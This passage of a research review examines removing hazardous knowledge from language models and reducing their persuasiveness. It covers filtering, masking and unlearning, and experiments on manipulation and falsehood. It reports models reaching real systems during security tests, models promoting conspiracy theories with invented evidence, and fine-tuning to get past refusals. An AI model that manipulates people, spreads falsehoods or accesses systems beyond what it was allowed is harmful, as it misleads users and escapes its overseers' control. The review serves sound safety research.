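However, a document is useful only to someone who can apply it. All 153 participants in the biology trial could search the web, but only nine completed the core tasks. A model can explain a public document, fit it to the user's situation and find out why an attempt failed. A model with gaps in its knowledge of weapons could still do this for a user who supplied the missing paper, as long as it kept enough of the surrounding science to understand the paper. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete some of that science, which would make the model less useful to ordinary researchers.

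### Could the most dangerous knowledge be isolated?

People who favour removing hazardous knowledge can accept most of this and still argue that the most dangerous knowledge is narrow. Siddiqui and colleagues would forbid detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever the context and whoever asks. Such a rule does little harm if almost nobody has a legitimate need for the answer, and it doesn't restrict the rest of virology.

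Ronchetti's results suggest that such knowledge can also be separated inside a model, despite the overlap. He recorded the internal activity of four models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, while they processed harmless questions closely matched to hazardous ones. In the late layers he wanted to edit, an average of 8% of the dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in that activity. He could therefore limit his edits to the other 92%, where they would barely affect the answers to harmless questions.

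Even if a model has spare dimensions, the hazardous knowledge may not lie in them. Whatever a hazardous task shares with its harmless counterpart lies along the protected dimensions, so this method doesn't remove it. That may be why the results varied so much between models. Compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% in one model but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in another. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data tests the idea more directly, because the model never learns that material.

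The case for isolation is much stronger in biology than in computer security. Biology has identifiable facts about particular pathogens that few people need, and some of them can't be worked out from general principles. Computer intruders often need no rare knowledge. According to Martin, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. When an attack does require something new, a capable model may discover it. AISI, for example, had planted no route into Zero Energy, so developers had no document describing one to filter out.

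## What does removing hazardous knowledge cost?

Developers can remove hazardous knowledge by leaving text out of the training data, by confining a subject to weights that they later delete, or by altering the finished model. In published results, the model loses anywhere from no measurable general ability to most of it. The loss depends on when the developer acts and on how many of the model's other abilities rely on the same knowledge.

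### Stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

Researchers can't safely publish a test of real weapons knowledge, so they use substitutes. The usual one is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security to be close to hazardous topics but harmless in themselves. One question, which any gene therapist could answer, asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

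Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A higher score suggests knowledge but doesn't prove it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare the options.

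Other researchers treat an ordinary subject, such as biology or medicine, as if it were hazardous. This lets them use models too small to answer WMDP questions, because they can instead measure the loss, the prediction error that pretraining reduces. If the loss on medical text rises, the model presumably knows less medicine.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that had never learned the biology behind WMDP. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this search, and a small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, judged the rest. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search flagged, 8.4% of the main training set. They replaced the dropped text by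 reusing some of what remained. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the hazardous questions. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests that included general knowledge, common sense and reading.

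The filter discarded a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier can catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues accept that losing so much text may affect a model in ways standard tests miss. They see this as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve, not a limit of filtering itself.

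Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. At the threshold they chose, the model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge. The model showed no significant loss in prose, code or MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

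Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a related field. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term. During training, the model either gets no feedback on its predictions of the medical tokens or sees a blank marker in their place.

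The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. With blank markers, it predicted medical text so poorly that an ordinary model could match it using about 1/7,000 of the training computation. Filtering whole documents weakened its predictions much less, and an ordinary model needed about 1/30 of the computation to match them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens also harmed biology knowledge less than filtering documents did. Some of the harm to neighbouring subjects therefore comes from imprecise filters.

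Developers already filter training data, but they publish little about the results. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are very secretive about such work. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants.

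A filtered model can still use a document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. This supports the earlier argument that filtering removes stored facts but leaves the model's ability to work with such facts.

### Confining a subject so that it can be deleted

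A filter fails on whatever text it misses. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is less affected by such mistakes. As described earlier, a reserved group of weights learns one subject, and the developer then sets those weights to zero. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. The researchers switched those weights off for a random tenth of the other articles and trained normally on the rest.

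The unmarked nine tenths still contain some biology, for instance in articles about medicine, but once the reserved weights begin to specialise, they also learn much of this biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a separate test by deleting Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. Up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The weights that remained after deletion had learned at most about as much from this unlabelled text as an ordinary model would learn from 2% of it.

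For the Wikipedia model, the researchers expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training could produce an equally good model with 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out neighbouring subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
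| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The penalties are negative because the filtered models used the freed computation to train on more general text. Masking slightly reduces general knowledge. Its advantage in biology is larger than it looks, because a 99% penalty leaves what ordinary training could achieve with 1% of the computation, compared with 5% for the simple filter. But that extra forgetting came with a much larger loss in medicine and chemistry.

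Filtering out biology seems bound to make a model somewhat worse at medicine and chemistry. Even the simple filter, which kept every article on those two subjects, had this effect, because biology articles help a model learn them. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect biology filter would do more damage.

Masking could in principle give a developer two models from one, since the reserved weights can be kept for trusted users and deleted for everyone else. But the version in the table was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. A looser version had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after, so it removed less biology overall than the version in the table.

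*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops this idea into a method called GRAM, which adds a removable module to each layer for every hazardous subject. In Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Developers can turn each subject's modules on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a subject's modules worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance did not fall. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its Claude models, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text rather than their performance on useful tasks.

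### Unlearning after training

Filtering and masking both require training a new model, which is very expensive for a large one. Unlearning starts from a finished model. In 2024, Li and colleagues published an influential unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with WMDP. RMU briefly trains the model on two sets of text, one with knowledge to forget and one with knowledge to keep. On the first set, it pushes the activations in a chosen layer towards random values, so that later layers receive noise. On the second, it holds them close to their original values. RMU changes only the weights in that layer and the two before it.

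Unlearning can appear to do little damage to a model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking removed slightly more hazardous knowledge as measured by multiple-choice questions, and filtering removed slightly more when the model judged each answer separately. Both had only minor effects on general ability. However, knowledge that a developer suppresses after training can return, so the small loss of ability may partly mean that the hazardous knowledge is still there.

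The trade-off was much worse in other experiments. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran 94 experiments with existing methods. The more cautious methods lowered scores on the material to be forgotten by only 1.6 percentage points on average. When the researchers applied them more forcefully to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the hazardous score fell further, but MMLU accuracy dropped to between 20% and 29.5%, roughly the level of guessing. They then developed a method that changes only the layers most responsible for the hazardous answers, about 3% of the network. It kept MMLU within 3 points of the original, which suggests that some of the damage came from changing weights that had little to do with the hazardous material.

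The method Ronchetti published in October 2026 was designed for dual-use knowledge. It protects the directions of internal activity that a model uses for harmless questions and edits only along the others. One version trains a small add-on to make hazardous text less probable and then merges it into the weights, and the other calculates the edit directly. Both left the models willing to answer at least 99% of the harmless questions.

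Ronchetti also tested the models on WMDP's computer security questions and on MMLU. The table shows how much of each score's margin above 25% the method removed, calculated from the published results. With stricter protection, the method can edit less of the network.

| Model and version | Hazardous knowledge removed | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained, medium protection | 5% | 2% |
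| Gemma-3-4B, calculated, loose protection | 38% | 23% |
| Granite-4.2-3B, trained, strict protection | 38% | 33% |
| Granite-4.2-3B, trained, medium protection | 77% | 73% |

In Qwen, the method greatly reduced how often the model complied with hazardous requests, but mainly by making it more likely to refuse. It removed hardly any knowledge. A fourth model, SmolLM3, almost never refused hazardous requests before or after the method was applied. In Granite, the method removed hazardous knowledge, but it also removed nearly as large a share of general knowledge. Granite still answered almost every harmless question, but that test recorded only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was good.

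Chen and colleagues removed a third of the measured hazardous knowledge by filtering training data, with no significant loss of general ability. Removing a similar share from Granite lowered its general score by a third. The comparison is rough because the models differed and one test covered weapons while the other covered computer security. Still, the results fit the view that keeping a model from learning a hazardous subject harms its general ability less than removing the knowledge afterward.

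### Does the cost come from the subject or from the training?

Unlearning biology could damage a model's knowledge of history because the subjects have something in common, or because ordinary training happened to store them in the same weights. Wybitul and colleagues tested the second explanation in September 2026, using the six small Wikipedia models mentioned earlier. They aimed to vary only how separately each model stored biology from other subjects.

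To do this, they trained each model normally at first and then switched to selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They left the reserved weights in place because they were using the masking only to separate biology from the rest. They then compared each model's internal activity on biology articles with its activity on other articles. By three measures, more masking led to more separation. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which divided the models into three that were more entangled and three that were more separated.

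The researchers ran three unlearning methods on every model, with several settings and five repetitions of each. They compared the side effects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning that the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The table shows how many times larger the side effects were in the most entangled model than in the most separated ones.

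| Unlearning method | What it does | Cost ratio, unrelated subjects | Cost ratio, medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology while lowering it on other text | About 4 | About 4 |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 | Slightly above 1 |
| RMU | Scrambles the activations on biology | About 4 | No clear difference |

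The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the two groups of models clearly differed. For weight divergence regularization, the difference was within the margin of error. RMU did so little damage to unrelated subjects in every model that a fourfold difference would hardly matter in practice, and one of the more entangled models did as well under RMU as the separated ones.

With weighted gradient ascent, the separated models avoided about three quarters of the loss from unlearning. All six models had the same subject (biology), training articles and unlearning methods, so that share of the loss seems to have come from how ordinary training arranges knowledge. The remaining quarter might come from the subject itself or from incomplete separation.

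The fourfold reduction may overstate the benefit of masking for two reasons. First, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than the separation between subjects. Shilov and colleagues had found that a fully masked model is poor at biology even before deletion, so the separated models may have had less biology to lose, and the researchers measured each rise in loss from the model's own starting point. Second, the reduction doesn't account for masking making the model slower to learn during training, so some of the harm from unlearning may have moved to that earlier stage.

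### From small models to large ones

DeepSeek-V3 is more than 2,000 times the size of the models in the entanglement experiment. Biology also made up 3.7% of the experiment's Wikipedia text, while hazardous material is probably much rarer in a commercial model's training data. None of the published experiments covered here measures what a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 loses when hazardous knowledge is removed, so developers have to extrapolate from trends.

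The trends are mostly encouraging as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. GRAM matched filtering at seven sizes between 50 million and 5 billion weights, and the gap between having a module on and off widened with size. In the test with Spanish stories, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the weights that were kept when the model was larger.

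These trends might reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a hazardous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Labelling may also become harder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but the developer of the most capable model has no better one to use. A strong model may also work out missing facts from harmless ones.

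The general finding of the entanglement experiment is therefore more likely to apply to large models than its exact numbers are. Large models also learn by adjusting shared weights, and ordinary training does not keep subjects separate. We don't know whether separating them would reduce the damage fourfold in a frontier model or by much less.

### Where removal is cheap, costly or self-defeating

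Removing facts about particular weapons seems to do little harm to a model's usefulness. These facts appear in few documents, few people have a good reason to ask for them, and filtering out similar material has not measurably reduced models' other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. It works less well on tendencies such as using toxic language, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. The main uncertainty is that all these tests used stand-ins for the real facts.

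Removing techniques that hazardous and legitimate work share, such as those for growing cells or assembling DNA, makes a model less useful for the legitimate work. The losses in medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia models, from 7% to 67%, show how much removal might harm neighbouring subjects. Better filters and more separation can reduce that harm. But in these experiments, losing the chosen subject itself counts as success, although for a dual-use subject much of that loss falls on honest users. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, an AI judge rated the model's answers to common health questions about ten times less correct. That was the intended result, but it would make the model less useful to patients and doctors. More precise removal doesn't help someone who needs the removed technique for legitimate work.

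Removing general skills such as planning and debugging would be self-defeating, because most uses of a model depend on them. None of these experiments involved removing them. Anthropic says that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Its success in deleting a cybersecurity module is consistent with this, because the module held what the model had learned from text labelled as cybersecurity. A model can also learn to find security flaws by training on ordinary code, and deleting the module would probably not remove that ability.

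## Can a model be made less persuasive without becoming less informative?

Persuasiveness is more like debugging than like facts about a weapon, because it depends on a general ability to explain and argue. In the largest experiments so far, models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information, so limiting how much a model says tends to make it less persuasive and less informative. Falsehood and pressure look easier to reduce without making the model less informative, although a model can also mislead people with true statements.

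### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the experiments work like the one described at the start, in which people rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Some ratings would change anyway, for example because people think harder the second time. Researchers therefore compare these participants with a control group, which might chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. If both groups average 45 at first, and the first group then rises to 58 and the control group to 46, the persuasive effect is 12 points.

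An average shift of 12 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. In their contest between AI systems and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the people who changed sides. Of those who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

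### What makes a model persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. The paper, which appeared in *Science*, compares several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 points |
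| Newer post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 points |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 points (not significant) |
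| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Smaller models can therefore be persuasive too. Personalisation, which many people fear most, never added more than a point, even when the researchers gave the model the participant's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion.

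The models probably persuaded people by giving them information. The researchers tried eight prompts, including storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic conversation about personal experience). The prompt to provide information worked best, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Models were also more persuasive in conditions where they made more fact-checkable claims. Each extra claim per conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

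The information prompt doesn't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt on four newer models and measured the share of people who took the model's side. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, but slightly increased the effect of the Claude, Gemini and Grok models. Developers therefore can't assume that asking a model for more facts will make it more persuasive, or that asking for fewer will make it less so.

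### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell in the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 points less accurate.

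The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

In an average conversation, the model made about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one. In the most persuasive conditions, it made about 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones. People in those conditions received about three times as much true information and seven times as much false information, so it's hard to say whether they ended up better informed.

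The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. In one test, the researchers prompted a Llama model to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence because the rise was so small, but other results are consistent with it. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Training open models on persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. A possible explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of facts it can reliably produce and starts to hallucinate. Better factual knowledge could then reduce the false claims without making the model less persuasive.

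Readers can't be relied on to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the contest with expert humans, participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied whether few or many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims also contributed as much as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

### Holding a model to human speed

That contest also came closest to directly testing what a model loses when its persuasiveness is removed. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament and four of whom were world champions. They helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points.

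Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any moment. The coached debaters made about 54% more claims than before, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.1 points. In the same experiment, some participants talked to AI systems that had to write at a debater's length and speed. These systems averaged 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply, while the unrestricted ones averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. The restricted systems only tied with the coached debaters.

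The researchers randomly assigned participants to restricted or unrestricted AI and measured what happened to both persuasion and information:

| | Unrestricted AI | AI at human length and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | About 13.8 points | About 9.6 points |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Rating for strength of arguments | | 11.8 points lower |
| Rating for how much people learned | | 11.8 points lower |

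The restriction removed about 30% of the persuasive effect and about two thirds of the claims. It harmed other qualities less. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and participants found the restricted AI more human. On this evidence, making an AI less persuasive means losing a large share of its claims. Further reductions may also require large cuts, because persuasion increased roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. On that pattern, cutting a conversation from 12 claims to 4 would reduce persuasion only about as much as cutting it from 36 to 12.

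However, Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to explain the AI systems' advantage, not to reduce it while losing as little information as possible. They measured only one trade-off between persuasion and information, and a more selective method might do better. They also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The ratings record how much people felt they had learned, but nobody tested what they knew afterwards. A reader might remember more from 12 well-chosen claims than from 37 presented quickly.

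### Telling a model to inform instead of persuade

A developer might try to remove a model's intention to persuade while keeping the information it gives. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants named the theory, explained why they believed it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones mattered.

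Telling the model to inform rather than persuade made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. Neither did warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the conversation as a debate. But the model became substantially less persuasive when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Its persuasiveness came mostly from its evidence, so it still persuaded people when told only to inform them.

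Halving the length of the replies also made no detectable difference, which seems to conflict with the result for AI at human speed. But the human-speed limit was much tighter, cutting replies to less than a fifth of their usual length. The model in the conspiracy experiment also had each participant's reasons and could pick evidence that answered them. And with about 130 people in most conditions, only a large loss, such as a halving of the effect, could be reliably detected. Still, the result suggests that shortening replies is not a dependable way to make a model less persuasive.

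### Studies in which models were no better than people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The difference between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of individual results (Hedges' g), was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09.

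This doesn't contradict the contest with expert humans, because the pooled studies tested something different. They used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages, most of them under 200 words. The outcomes ranged from changes in attitude to ratings of how convincing a message seemed. A model can't use its speed or answer objections in one short message, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The results also varied widely between studies, so models may have done better or worse than people in some cases even though the average was near zero.

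*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a later study, also used single texts. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as whether to enlarge the Supreme Court. Texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did, although the model had instructions to persuade and details about each reader.

The researchers' own model was more persuasive. They started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise tended to refuse to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, which increased the average change in attitude by 73%, a modest effect compared with the variation between readers. Finally, they trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. This had no detectable further effect, perhaps because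 the arguments came from the same collection as the previous stage's.

These results partly reverse those in *Science*, where copying persuasive conversations did little and choosing between candidate replies helped more. The difference may come from the models, the training data or the use of single texts. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study. But in both sets of experiments, some forms of post-training increased persuasiveness without a larger model. Developers could avoid such training, but it is unclear how much less informative this would make their models, because Dalmiere and colleagues measured only attitudes, not the number or accuracy of the claims in their texts.

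### Persuasion by pressure

Developers may want to make a model less manipulative rather than less persuasive overall. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation tries to bypass the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. For example, a model might support a housing policy by citing good evidence that it would lower rents, or by suggesting that only a selfish person could oppose it. On this account, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves.

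Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model promoted a public policy, an investment or a health supplement without revealing its goal. For some participants, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, social pressure and false urgency. For others, they gave it the same goal without instructing it to use these tactics, and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards.

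In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or led them to sign a petition or donate. An appeal to guilt contains no information about a policy, so a model can presumably drop it without becoming less informative.

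Pressure may work better on other subjects, such as investments and supplements, where the manipulative version was more effective on at least one measure for each subject. The tactic may also matter. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it attacked an opposing group. These are only correlations, and the model may have used different tactics on different people.

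Researchers have tested flattery less directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people's beliefs changed more in conversations with more factual argument, but not in those with more rapport or empathy. This suggests that a model doesn't need flattery to correct a false belief. The finding doesn't show how persuasive flattery would be when a model agrees with the user.

### Persuasion by falsehood

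*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of reducing only false persuasion. GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory with participants who were unsure about it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | GPT-4o, no truth instruction | GPT-4o, told to be accurate |
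|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against the theory | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed about 60% of the harmful effect. The beneficial effect fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Restricting a model's length and speed reduces the benefit more. Part of the reduction in harm came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before.

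The remaining effect is harder to remove. A model can mislead people without saying anything false by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which is called paltering. Someone promoting the theory that governments control people through aircraft trails could truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments and that some have tried to change the weather. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find nothing wrong. To avoid paltering, a model would have to judge whether its whole argument supports a true conclusion.

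In one study, a fact-checking system rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so an instruction to be accurate favoured one side. Politics is harder. On a question such as how high the minimum wage should be, honest people disagree about values as well as facts, and a model could argue well for either side with accurate claims. An instruction to be accurate would then limit false claims but not persuasion.

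Models also don't always follow instructions to be truthful. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that, in three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates. According to a commentary on the study in Nature Asia (2025), persuasion by AI can spread such uneven inaccuracies even when a model is explicitly told to be truthful. Whoever writes a model's instructions can also leave this one out, and a campaign that wants to mislead people has no reason to include it.

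### Persuasion that people want

Persuasiveness can be useful. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treat a persuasive argument as part of a helpful reply, and count vivid examples and emotional appeals in its favour. A user who asks for a campaign speech wants it to persuade, so a developer who made the model less persuasive in every reply would make it worse at an ordinary writing task, even if the facts it gave stayed the same.

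Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, arguments against a conspiracy theory made people less willing to spread it. The proportion who would publicly share a post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Corrections also worked on people whom a model had just misled. In the first experiment, a second conversation rebutting the false claims reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below its original level. But such conversations may not teach people to judge claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that they built no lasting skill at telling true from false.

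Charities could benefit too. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. The model's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, so it again relied largely on information. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A fraudulent charity could give a model the same instructions, and a donor who doesn't check the claims could not tell that charity from an honest one.

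### What developers allow

Developers' published policies mostly target manipulation rather than ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to mention manipulation or related ideas in their model documentation. Google went further with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing results from harmful manipulation tests in the model card and in a report under its safety framework. The EU's AI Act is narrower and bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

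In practice, models will usually argue for a political position. The four models in the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le did so every time. They differ more when the position is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories and gave them permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
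|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and people believed the theory less afterwards. It also argued effectively against conspiracy theories when the researchers asked it to. A developer can therefore build a model that resists promoting falsehoods and still persuades people of the truth. The other three models also had safeguards, but these rarely stopped them from promoting the theories.

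## How can a fixable defect be told from a failure that comes with the capability?

Because GPT-5.2 could resist promoting conspiracy theories and still be persuasive, the three models that usually promoted them probably had a fixable defect. Comparing similar models in this way is one of five tests for telling such a defect from a failure that comes with the capability:

1. Does an equally capable model exist without the failure?
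2. Does better training reduce the failure while the model stays equally useful?
3. Is there a proved lower bound on the failure, and which assumption could a developer give up to escape it?
4. Would the same output be right for another user?
5. Does the removal cost stay high when developers train the model differently?

Three of these five tests build on published work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety with capability across dozens of models, a broad version of looking for an equally capable model without the failure. The test of better training follows Orgad and colleagues' definition of a separable behaviour, and the test of different training follows Wybitul and colleagues' experiment with six small models. The tests about lower bounds and other users, and the use of all five together, come from combining arguments in earlier sections and are not an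 established standard.

### What the tests measure and how they mislead

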